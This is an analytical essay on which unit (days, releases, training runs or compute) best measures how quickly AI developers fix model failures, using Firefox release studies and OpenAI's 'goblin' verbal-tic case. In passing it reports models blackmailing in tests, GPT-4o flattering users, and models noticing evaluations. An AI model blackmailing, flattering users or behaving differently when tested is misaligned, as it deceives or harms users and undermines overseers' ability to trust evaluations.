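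Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* reports extensive tests of the execution-time model on more than 20 systems. The model can also convert execution time back into dates. Lyu writes that switching from calendar time to execution time made the models much simpler and their predictions better. This shows that calendar time can be the wrong unit even when everyone uses it, but not which unit suits fixes, because Musa measured how soon failures appear rather than how soon developers fix them.

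Duchesne's method assumes that a unit's history of use doesn't depend on when it fails. Language-model release schedules can break the equivalent assumption, because a developer may bring a release forward once an important fix is ready. Such a fix always takes one release, however long the engineers worked on it, which makes release counts look like a better measure of repair time than they are.

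### How many fixes the test needs

If each release has the same chance of success, then doubling the number of releases per year roughly doubles the rate at which fixes arrive per day. The test has to detect that difference. A standard formula from medical trials, which Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains, gives the number of events needed to tell two rates apart. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, with equal groups, it comes to

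fixes needed = 31.4 / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the ratio of the two rates. Failures that are still open provide some information, but they don't count towards this total.

| Schedules compared | Ratio | Fixes needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| One release a year and one a month | 12 | about 5 |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, October 2025 to October 2026 | 6 | about 10 |
| All Anthropic releases, 2024 and early 2026 (Segreto's averages) | 4 | about 17 |
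| Opus, first three gaps after Opus 4 and latest three | 1.6 | about 130 |

The smallest sample sizes are unrealistically low. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* warns that the formula is accurate only when the answer is in the dozens. The formula also treats each fix as independent, but many fixes can arrive in the same release. In the Haiku comparison, any fix that waited for a new Haiku reached users on 7 October 2026. Ten such fixes would provide little more evidence about the schedule than one, so the test needs many releases as well as many failures.

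It also takes more data to show that two distributions are the same than to show that they differ. With few fixes, the curves may seem to agree on both clocks only because the data are too noisy to separate them. Showing that fixes on one schedule arrive no more than 1.3 times as fast as on the other would take about 360 fixes, according to the version of the formula that NIVEDI gives for this purpose. Duchesne ran into a similar limit with simulated samples of 100 units, where the weight of the second measure in one of the models was nearly impossible to estimate precisely. Precise estimates also require usage histories that differ widely between units.

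A realistic target is several hundred dated fixes from model lines with very different schedules. Comparing lines from the same period would help, since a comparison of 2024 with 2026 would also reflect changes in staff, methods and computing power.

No public collection of this kind appears to exist for language models. The closest available data are comparisons between versions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) covers 72 models and finds that newer ones generally commit fewer safety violations, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. The decline was consistent for Claude and GPT but less so for Gemini and Qwen. These data can't separate the effect of time from the effect of the number of releases, because later models usually have more predecessors. They also don't show when anyone first reported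 a failure.

*Whisper Leak* (2025) reports when several companies dealt with the same flaw, which is rare. In June 2025, researchers told 28 providers about a flaw that could reveal information about encrypted chats. OpenAI and xAI dealt with it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some others declined to fix it or hadn't replied by November. The flaw was in how providers send out a model's answers, so they could correct it without releasing a new model. These dates therefore can't show whether fixes for failures of behaviour follow the release schedule.

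There is much more data on fix times for ordinary software. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) mentions one analysis of how long issues stayed open in 2,000 GitHub projects. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes security flaws on to software vendors. The median time from report to released fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

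The median may be steady because the programme gives vendors 120 days to fix each flaw, rather than because calendar time is the right unit. Lbath and colleagues also give medians for flaws that outsiders reported in Chrome, of 50 days for 2020 to 2023 and 44 days for 2025. Chrome changed from six-week to four-week releases in the middle of the first period, so these figures can't show the effect of that change.

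Researchers could build a collection for language models by running one set of tests on every past version. Skipping versions would hide relapses, as with Claude Haiku's doctests. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, found three Chinese model families that got worse before they improved. Open-weight models suit this work best because anyone with a copy can keep running the old versions. Anthropic has retired Opus 4 from its own service, so outsiders can no longer test it there.

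### What calendar time leaves out

Days are easier to compare than releases, but they don't measure effort. Suppose one failure stays open for 200 days because nobody works on it, and then one engineer fixes it in five days, while another failure takes ten engineers 40 days to fix. The first takes about five times as long, but the second takes 80 times as much work. Lyu lists staff working time and the number of test cases as possible substitutes when execution time isn't available. Outsiders could use these measures only if AI developers published the records.

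A single average in days also hides differences between failures. In *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025), a study of Java and Python programs, many bugs were gone within a day or a week, while most of the others lasted much longer, up to months or years.

Such a mixture also breaks the third model. If half of all failures have a half-life of 10 days and the other half 500 days, about 3.4% of the open failures get fixed on the first day. After 60 days the daily rate is 0.25%, because almost all the failures with the 10-day half-life have been fixed. The developer would seem to have slowed down even though its work had not changed.

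How a failure is reported to the developer may also affect how quickly it gets fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Google's Big Sleep agent reported to them in a curated programme, but only 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent to maintainers directly. The two sets of flaws also differed in age, severity and validity, so the reporting method may explain only part of the gap. Anyone comparing two developers' times to fix should still check that they received similar failures in similar ways.

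The amount of use in a day also varies widely between products. If a failure affects one answer in 100,000, a product that gives 10 million answers a day and takes 100 days to fix it produces 10,000 bad answers. A product that gives a billion answers a day and takes 10 days produces 100,000. Users of the second product receive ten times as many bad answers, even though its developer fixes the failure in a tenth of the time. Musa objected to calendar time for a similar reason, but measured use in processor hours instead of answers.

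Epoch AI's index shows that models now improve more in a given number of days than they used to. If a failure becomes more harmful as models become more capable, one that takes 180 days to fix may now grow more harmful before the fix arrives than it would have in the past.

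## What software projects found when they released more often

Data on ordinary software is the nearest substitute for the missing data on language models. In 2011, Mozilla switched from releasing a major version of its Firefox web browser every 12 to 18 months to releasing one every six weeks. Its public bug tracker shows when people reported each problem and when a developer marked it fixed, so researchers could measure the effect of the switch in both days and releases.

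da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, in *The Impact of Rapid Release Cycles on the Integration Delay*, compared 72,114 issue reports, which cover bugs, improvements and new features. Of these, 34,673 belong to versions 1.0 to 4.0, from the slow schedule, and 37,441 to versions 5 to 27, from the rapid one.

They measured how long a finished fix waits for a release, in both days and releases. The delay in days runs from when a developer marks the issue as fixed to the release that contains the fix. The delay in releases is the number of releases in between that don't include it. If a developer marks an issue as fixed on 1 March and new versions come out on 31 March and 30 April, with the fix only in the second, the delay is 60 days, or one release.

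Both measures start later than the time to fix, and a delay of one release corresponds to a release count of at least two.

### Faster repairs and longer waits

| Median time | Slow schedule | Rapid schedule |
|---|---|---|
| From report to finished fix | 19 days | 11 days |
| From finished fix to release | 54 days | 104 days |

After the switch, developers finished their fixes sooner, but the finished fixes took almost twice as long to reach users. The medians in the paper's results differ by 50 days, an increase of 93%, while its abstract gives a difference of 57 days, or 54%. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on Integration Delay* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, also gives 50 days.

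The total time from report to release hardly changed. When one issue from each period is picked at random, the one from the slow schedule took longer about 52% of the time.

That is consistent with the table, even though the two stages there add up to 73 days on the slow schedule and 115 on the rapid one. The medians of two stages don't necessarily add up to the median of the whole, especially when some issues take very long. The main gain for users was a more predictable wait. Half of the issues fell within 29 days of the median total time on the rapid schedule, compared with 154 days on the slow one.

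### Why finished fixes waited

da Costa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to point releases. On the slow schedule, Mozilla published 7 major versions and 104 minor ones. On the rapid schedule, it published 23 major versions and 50 minor ones. The minor releases of the slow period mostly contained security and stability fixes, and they brought a finished fix to users after a median of only 25 days.

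Counting only major versions can make the wait for a fix look longer than it was. Firefox 3.6 came out on 21 January 2010 and Firefox 4 followed 425 days later, so a fix that just missed 3.6 would seem to have waited more than a year. But Khomh, Adams and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality* that Firefox 3.6 had 22 point releases. When da Costa and colleagues included minor releases, the median gap between releases was 40 days on the slow schedule and 42 on the rapid one.

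The contrast between yearly and six-weekly releases therefore came largely from leaving out the minor releases. In about 70% of random pairs, a fix on the rapid schedule arrived sooner than one that waited for a major version on the slow schedule. But rapid-schedule fixes arrived later than those in the slow schedule's minor releases, which were numerous enough that fixes arrived later overall on the rapid schedule.

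Even the medians of 40 and 42 days depend on which releases the gaps are measured between. The 73 releases of the rapid period came out over about 39 months, an average of one every 16 days, so if they were all put in a single list, half of the gaps couldn't have been 42 days or longer. The researchers probably measured gaps within each release line, since Mozilla also maintained an Extended Support Release for organisations that couldn't update every six weeks. Gaps within a line are the more useful figure for a user who stays on that line.

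Mozilla's testing process also explains much of the wait. On the rapid schedule, each version spent six weeks in each of three test channels (Nightly, Aurora and Beta) before its public release. Fixes normally entered at Nightly. A fix finished halfway through Nightly's six weeks spent three more weeks there and then twelve in Aurora and Beta, a total of 105 days. Mozilla released two other versions in that time.

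This estimate is almost exactly the 104-day median, so the test channels alone could account for the typical wait. In the conversion formulas, they correspond to a cut-off 84 days before each release, with a release every 42 days. Developers could put an urgent fix straight into a later channel but rarely did.

### Slowest in releases, fastest in days

The two units can rank projects in opposite orders. *An Empirical Study of the Integration Time of Fixed Issues* (da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2017) compared Firefox, on its rapid release schedule, with two projects that released less often, the programming tool Eclipse and the software-diagram editor ArgoUML.

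| Project | Median gap between releases | Fixes that missed at least one release | Median wait for a finished fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 42 days | 98% | 107 days |
| Eclipse | 112 days | about 60% | 166 days |
| ArgoUML | 180 days | 34% | 146 days |

Firefox's fixes had the longest delays when measured in releases but the shortest when measured in days. Most of them (89%) missed exactly two releases, as expected with three test channels. Developers typically had about half of the cycle left when they finished a Firefox fix that missed a release, so last-minute work wasn't the main cause.

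An Eclipse developer made the same point about units in the survey that accompanied da Costa and colleagues' main study. A fix that misses two releases on a six-week cycle is delayed by 12 weeks, but a fix finished early in a six-month cycle can wait longer than that without missing a release.

Firefox's own developers disagreed about the longer wait. Of the 14 who commented on it, six agreed with the finding and five disputed it, including one who remembered the old schedule as much slower. Two of those who agreed said that developers used to rush changes into a long-awaited release, whereas with frequent releases they could hold a change back and polish it. Such impressions can be far from the tracker's data. Fourteen Firefox respondents thought that about 90% of fixes went into the next possible release, but the true figure for the very next release was 2%. (Some may have meant the first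 release that the test channels allowed.)

The data from the slow period are less complete, which weakens the comparison between schedules. The researchers could link only 77% of the code changes in that period to an issue, compared with 97% in the rapid period. They checked whether larger changes or more new features in the rapid period explained the longer wait, and found that neither did.

Finished Firefox fixes were still waiting weeks to ship in 2026, so *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* announced up to three scheduled point releases between major versions, which then came every four weeks. Firefox 152 had six point releases. On 1 September, Mozilla moved to a major version every two weeks. Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026) describes the change as a way to deliver fixes sooner, without doubling the number of features.

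Faster schedules also shorten support promises that are counted in releases. *Moving Firefox to a faster 4-week release cycle* (Kothari and Or, 2019) announced an earlier speedup, and a reader commented that developers who support the "last two versions" should reconsider that policy. Two versions cover eight weeks on a four-week cycle but only four weeks on the current two-week cycle.

### Whether developers really worked faster

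Khomh and colleagues studied Firefox bugs linked to crashes. They compared versions 3.6 and 4, including their point releases, with versions 5 to 9, which followed the rapid schedule. For bugs that users ran into after a release, the median time from report to fix fell from 16 days to 6.

Developers also fixed a smaller share of those bugs under the rapid schedule. They fixed at least half in nearly all the slow-schedule versions, but in none of the rapid-schedule versions. A quality engineer at Mozilla explained that a long cycle had given developers time for both easy and hard bugs, while "now the harder ones get pushed out to later releases."

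Censoring could account for some of the drop from 16 days to 6. The median covers only fixed bugs, and slower fixes for versions 5 to 9, the newest in the data, may not have been finished when the data was collected. The Firefox team also grew, from an average of 145 developers contributing code each month on the slow schedule to 227 on the rapid one. One of the quality engineers recalled that Mozilla had changed several other things at the same time, because Firefox 4 had taken so long and been so painful to finish. Developers probably fixed many bugs faster after the switch, but the data can't show how much of that came from the schedule.

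### A null result from 420 projects

*Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues, 2021) covers 420 open-source projects on GitHub, so its results depend less on the history of any one project. The projects had about 64,000 releases and 328,000 reports labelled as bugs. Each project's average time between releases was 5 to 35 days.

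For each project, they calculated the average number of days from opening a bug report to closing it. They also calculated a survival ratio, roughly the number of releases a bug outlives before someone closes it. The ratio excludes bugs closed before the next release. They also measured the share of bugs fixed and the time developers took to assign each bug to someone.

The researchers then sorted releases into five bands by the number of days until the next one: 2–5, 6–20, 21–35, 36–365, and 366 or more. They wrote each project as a string of letters, one per release. A program grouped projects with similar strings and merged any groups whose results didn't differ significantly. On every measure, all 420 projects ended up in one group. Seven other ways of drawing the bands gave the same result.

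Cycle length must affect either how many days a bug takes to fix or how many releases it survives. If bugs stay open for 30 days everywhere, they survive about six releases in a project that releases every five days, but only one in a project that releases every 30 days. Finding no difference in either measure therefore suggests that the method couldn't detect even large effects, perhaps because many projects mix short and long gaps between releases.

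Jansen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.234 between how irregular a project's release schedule was and how long its fixes took, which they treated as no correlation. It is weak, but chance would almost never produce one that large among 420 projects. Irregular schedules may tend to have longer gaps between releases, so the correlation could reflect a cycle-length effect that the main test missed.

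The study provides little evidence about moving from yearly to monthly releases, because all the projects already released often. Its main set of bands groups release intervals from 36 days to a year together, a range that includes every gap between Claude Opus releases since Opus 4. A larger change in release frequency seems to matter in some projects. Jansen and colleagues cite research on Eclipse, whose developers assigned and fixed bugs faster after moving from yearly to quarterly releases.

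### Software patches and retrained models

A programmer can usually trace a bug to particular lines of code and change only those. A language-model developer instead changes the training data or rewards, which can alter many behaviours at once, as with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users.

Software patches can also have side effects. Da Costa and colleagues cite a study in which the number of reopened bugs rose by 7% after Firefox switched to more frequent releases. But Mozilla can remove one faulty patch and keep the rest of a release, whereas OpenAI had to withdraw the whole GPT-4o update, including anything in it that worked.

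A single fix date is less informative for a model than for conventional software. Many software bugs recur whenever the same conditions do, so one test can confirm a repair, and the repair usually lasts until someone changes the code around it. A model's failure rate can take hundreds of runs to measure, and any later round of training may raise it again.

Outsiders also have fewer dates to work with. Mozilla's tracker separates the time developers spend on a fix from the time the finished fix waits to be released. AI developers usually publish only the release date, though outsiders may also know when someone first reported the failure. With only those two dates, the Firefox researchers would have seen almost no change after the switch and missed both the faster repairs and the longer waits.

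The split is harder to define for a model, even inside the company. An engineer might write new training examples in a day, then wait weeks for the next training run to start, and nobody knows whether the examples work until it ends. The closest equivalent of Mozilla's "fixed" date is the day a snapshot first passes the test. That might be a stricter standard than Mozilla's date, which shows only that a developer considered the work done. In the 2017 comparison, 17% of Firefox fixes also went through the tracker's "verified" stage.

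The 104-day wait came from Mozilla's own test channels, and the faster repairs came partly from a larger team, so the size of the Firefox effects is no basis for predicting anything about Claude or GPT. The arithmetic of the two units, including the delay that a long testing period adds, also applies to language models because it doesn't depend on what a fix consists of.

The lesson about point releases matters even more for language models, because some of their updates have no version number. Suppose a company releases one new model a year and updates it in place every month, then switches to releasing a new model every month with no updates in between. A list of model names would show twelve times as many releases a year, but users would get fixes no sooner than before.

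## Counting training runs instead of releases

A new model can't remove a failure at its source if the developer trained it before anyone knew the cause. When releases come every month or two and training takes longer than that, this can be true of several models in a row. Counting training runs excludes these models, because a model counts as a new attempt at a fix only if its training run began, or changed, after engineers found the cause.

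Whether we count releases or training runs affects what people can conclude when several releases in a row still have a failure. Suppose each model trained after a diagnosis has a 50% chance of being free of the failure. Three such models in a row would all have it only one time in eight, so a critic could reasonably suspect that the developer is bad at fixing it. But if all three models were already in training when engineers found the cause, their failures are almost no evidence of how well the developer fixes problems.

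### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a case in unusual detail. After GPT-5.1 was released in ChatGPT on 12 November 2025, a day before its API release, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of strange creatures in the answers asked colleagues to add "goblin" and "gremlin" to the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

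Mentions of the creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second analysis led to the cause. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and one option, Nerdy, had a system prompt that included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

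The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared answers the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creature words. OpenAI had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the prompt.

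Reused data can spread a habit like this further. Developers often take answers that a model produced during training and use them as examples for later fine-tuning. Answers with goblins had scored well, so some of them became examples, and the model learned the habit again from its own output. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

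OpenAI retired the Nerdy option in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When it came out on 23 April, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy option. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction was never to bring up goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

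Retiring Nerdy should have cut goblin mentions by about two thirds, assuming its former users then saw them as often as everyone else did. OpenAI's data do show a drop in GPT-5.4 at that point, without any training or new release. The rate rose again with GPT-5.5 because the training data still contained goblin mentions.

### The goblins in releases, days and runs

The table counts training runs for OpenAI's top general-purpose models, starting from the launch of GPT-5.1. All the training behind one released model counts as a single run.

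| Unit | To GPT-5.5 (still failing) | To GPT-5.6 (result unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 3 | 4 |
| Days | 162 | 239 |
| Runs that began or changed after OpenAI found the cause | 0 | 0 or 1 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 before it knew what caused the goblin problem, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when it found out. Counting releases makes all three look like missed chances to fix it. GPT-5.2 did correct other failures. According to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the share of ChatGPT answers with at least one error fell from 8.8% with the previous model's Thinking version to 6.2% with GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2 couldn't have benefited from the goblin diagnosis, which OpenAI made almost three months after that model's release at the earliest.

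A count of zero runs also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it leaves out the time the company took to find the cause. OpenAI first measured the goblins after launching GPT-5.1 but traced them to Nerdy only after launching GPT-5.4, at least 113 days after the GPT-5.1 launch. If it had investigated further in November, it might have removed the reward before training GPT-5.5. Anyone who publishes a run count should therefore also publish the time from first report to diagnosis. In this case the diagnosis date is uncertain by up to 55 days, because OpenAI's account places it between GPT-5.4's launch on 5 March and the account's own publication on 29 April.

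GPT-5.6 was the next chance for a fix. OpenAI introduced it on 26 June (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*) and began rolling it out in ChatGPT on 9 July. OpenAI therefore had at least 58 days after the diagnosis, which may have been enough to redo the later stages of training with filtered data. The failure lasted at least until GPT-5.5, but no goblin rates for GPT-5.6 or any later model appear to be public, so it is unknown whether or when OpenAI fixed it.

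Developers rarely publish figures on such habits. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, found no general measure of verbal tics in xAI's documentation for Grok 4.7. For that model, it cites three user comments from one discussion thread.

Outsiders could still test how often a model mentions goblins. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without GPT-5.5's goblin instruction. Running the same prompts with and without it would show how much the instruction suppresses the habit. If a later model rarely mentioned goblins without any such instruction, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had fixed the problem in training.

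### What counts as a run

A training run is one pass through a training procedure that turns one set of weights into another. Most released models come from several runs of different kinds, and each kind can remove different failures.

| Kind of run | Starting point | Failures it can remove at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Random weights | Gaps in knowledge, and habits from the bulk of the text |
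| Supervised fine-tuning | An existing model | Habits copied from example answers |
| Reinforcement learning | An existing model | Behaviour that a reward encourages |
| Distillation | Usually a smaller model than its "teacher" | Faults copied from the teacher's outputs |

It makes sense to count the kind of training run that caused the failure. The goblins came from a reward and from example answers, so the runs to count are those for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. A new base model would probably not fix the problem, and some evidence suggests that one didn't.

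That evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the chart as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then steady improvement from GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 therefore probably had a better base model than GPT-5.2, but the goblins increased anyway.

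A training run should count as a new attempt only if the developer changed the part of the training that produced the failure. If OpenAI had trained another model on the unfiltered examples after its diagnosis, that run should not count, because those examples were the source of the goblins.

Distillation makes this harder to check, because the relevant run may belong to a model that nobody outside the company has used. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but not released it. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic used the model to generate training data and help score answers for an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The following month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that a larger model had played any part in training 3.5 Sonnet. If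 the claim were true, a fault in the unreleased Opus could have spread to Sonnet, and retraining Sonnet on the same data might not have removed it.

Model lines can also merge. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to combine the training methods of its Codex and GPT-5 models, and GPT-5.4 then incorporated that model's coding abilities. A tester who finds a failure in GPT-5.4 may have to trace it through both earlier lines.

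### Several releases from one base

OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025 as a version of o3 that thinks for longer, and said that both used the same underlying model. If we count releases, o3-pro would count as a new chance to fix a failure found in o3. But because the underlying model was the same, the release could not correct a fault in the weights, though longer thinking might have made the fault appear less often.

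Such clear statements are uncommon, and outsiders usually have to infer which models share a base. Pretraining loss offers one clue. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to OpenAI's chart by publishing Anthropic's own losses. He also set the losses of both companies' models against their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives these figures for OpenAI:

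| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly equal losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are consistent with a shared base but don't prove it. GPT-4's loss was also close, at about 0.91, even though GPT-4 and GPT-4o almost certainly came from different pretraining runs. They use different tokenizers (the schemes that split text into tokens), and a model with a new tokenizer normally needs its own run. The change of tokenizer may also make their losses less comparable than they look.

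Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. In one version of Anthropic's blackmail test, the blackmail rate fell from 63% for Sonnet 3.6 to 1% for Sonnet 3.7. Whether or not the models share a base, their behaviour changed a lot while their loss, a measure of pretraining, barely changed.

A model's knowledge cutoff is another clue. *GPT-5.2登場 知識は2025年8月まで刷新、最高性能の“代償”とは* (一色, 2025) reports that GPT-5.1 and earlier models had knowledge cutoffs no later than September 2024, whereas GPT-5.2's was August 2025. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.2 on newer text, but it could have done so by continuing to pretrain an existing base model instead of starting again from random weights. The nearly flat loss up to GPT-5.2 is consistent with continued pretraining, but also with a new run that turned out about as well as the old one.

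For recent Claude models, the evidence is weaker still. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses from prices and from when Anthropic could get certain chips that Opus 4.8 shares a pretraining run with Opus 4.0. If the guess is right, the five releases from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.8 brought no new pretraining run, and a failure that only pretraining could fix could not have gone away in just over a year.

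### Training runs in European law

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which companies have duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They count a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Any further development by the original provider, including fine-tuning after the model goes on sale, belongs to the same lifecycle and never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

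Under this rule, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 would count as one model if they share a base, however different their names and abilities are. A provider therefore can't make an old model count as new by renaming it. But the unit is too coarse for measuring fixes, because a provider could introduce a failure, correct it and introduce it again within what counts as a single model.

Under the guidelines, a different rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. It becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute (the number of arithmetic operations) as the original training. Suppose the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Another company that used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the model would have a new model, but the original developer could use the same amount and still have the old one. The developer's cumulative total would then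 be 1.3 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold for extra systemic-risk duties.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out a weakness in the one-third test. It reports that institutions have materially changed a model's capabilities by fine-tuning it on fairly small datasets, using far less than a third of the original compute. Behaviour can change in a similar way. In the goblin case, a single reward for one personality changed how the whole model wrote.

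Developers' own safety policies also need a rule for when a model has changed enough to need new tests. Some developers specify in their frameworks when they will test models for dangerous capabilities, according to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Release alone is a poor trigger for these tests because companies use some models internally without releasing them, including the model with the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve.

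### Hidden runs and continuous training

The main practical objection to counting training runs is that outsiders can't see them. Anthropic told investors on 26 October 2026 that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month, and it released Claude Fable 5.2 two weeks later. The release count went up before the next pretraining run had started. Amodei later said the start had moved from November to January. As Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run begin.

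Even researchers with deep access can't always publish what they learn. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied about eleven weeks of Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the company's acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

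Post-training may not divide neatly into runs. OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March and updated that model on 16 March. Each change could have come from a new run, from more training of the previous version, or from a different snapshot of the same run. The boundary between pretraining and later stages isn't fixed either. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in training methods can blur it.

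An alternative is to count changes to the training data and rewards, whether or not they coincide with a new run. But a company that adjusts its data weekly would make about 50 attempts a year, while one that saves its changes for a quarterly update would make four. The count would still depend on how a developer schedules its work, which is the main weakness of counting releases.

Another problem is that developers fix many failures without a new base model, and some without any training. Anthropic reduced blackmail in its experiments by fine-tuning, and retiring Nerdy took no training. A failure can also disappear by luck when a developer changes its training for other reasons. If nobody finds the cause, there is no diagnosis to count runs from, so the count stays at zero even though users no longer see the failure.

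For these reasons, a yes-or-no question about each release is more useful than trying to number the training runs: did the developer change the part of the training that caused the failure before finishing the model? OpenAI answered this for GPT-5.5 in one sentence, without revealing how large the run was or when it began. Safety reports could answer it for every known failure. Readers could then see which releases were real attempts at a fix, and a model that still failed after such a change would deserve more criticism than GPT-5.5 does.

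### Whether compute would work better

Measuring fixes in compute doesn't require deciding where one training run stops and the next begins, because compute is a total count of operations. The size of a fix would be the number of operations a developer used for training between finding the failure and releasing a model without it.

The published figures are too rough to compare training compute between releases. According to Faisal, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is only an upper limit, and it doesn't apply to every model. It isn't precise enough to determine whether Opus 4.8 took more compute than Opus 4.7, or how much of either total went to post-training.

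Compute has little to do with whether a developer addressed a failure, so better figures wouldn't make it a good measure. Suppose pretraining takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the fine-tuning that removes a certain fault takes a thousandth as much. If engineers do the fine-tuning straight away, the fix takes 5 × 10²² operations. If they first pretrain another model, leaving the faulty reward in place, and only then do the fine-tuning, the total is about a thousand times higher, even though they made one real attempt in both cases. Removing the goblin reward may have needed no extra compute.

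The same amount of compute also achieves more in some years than in others. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He says compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect and warns that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some powerful models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

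Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms but not reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the capability index. Loss would be an even worse measure of progress on behaviour such as GPT-4o's flattery, which came from post-training.

Compute might be a suitable unit for failures that become less common as models get larger. Kaplan's post includes scores from an automated test for misaligned behaviour (lower is better). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) lists them, in order of increasing model size, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Release order alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Haiku 5.5 came out two weeks after Opus 5.5 and did worse. Kaplan cautions that models have become better at noticing when they are being tested. If larger models notice more often, part of their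 advantage may not carry over to ordinary use.
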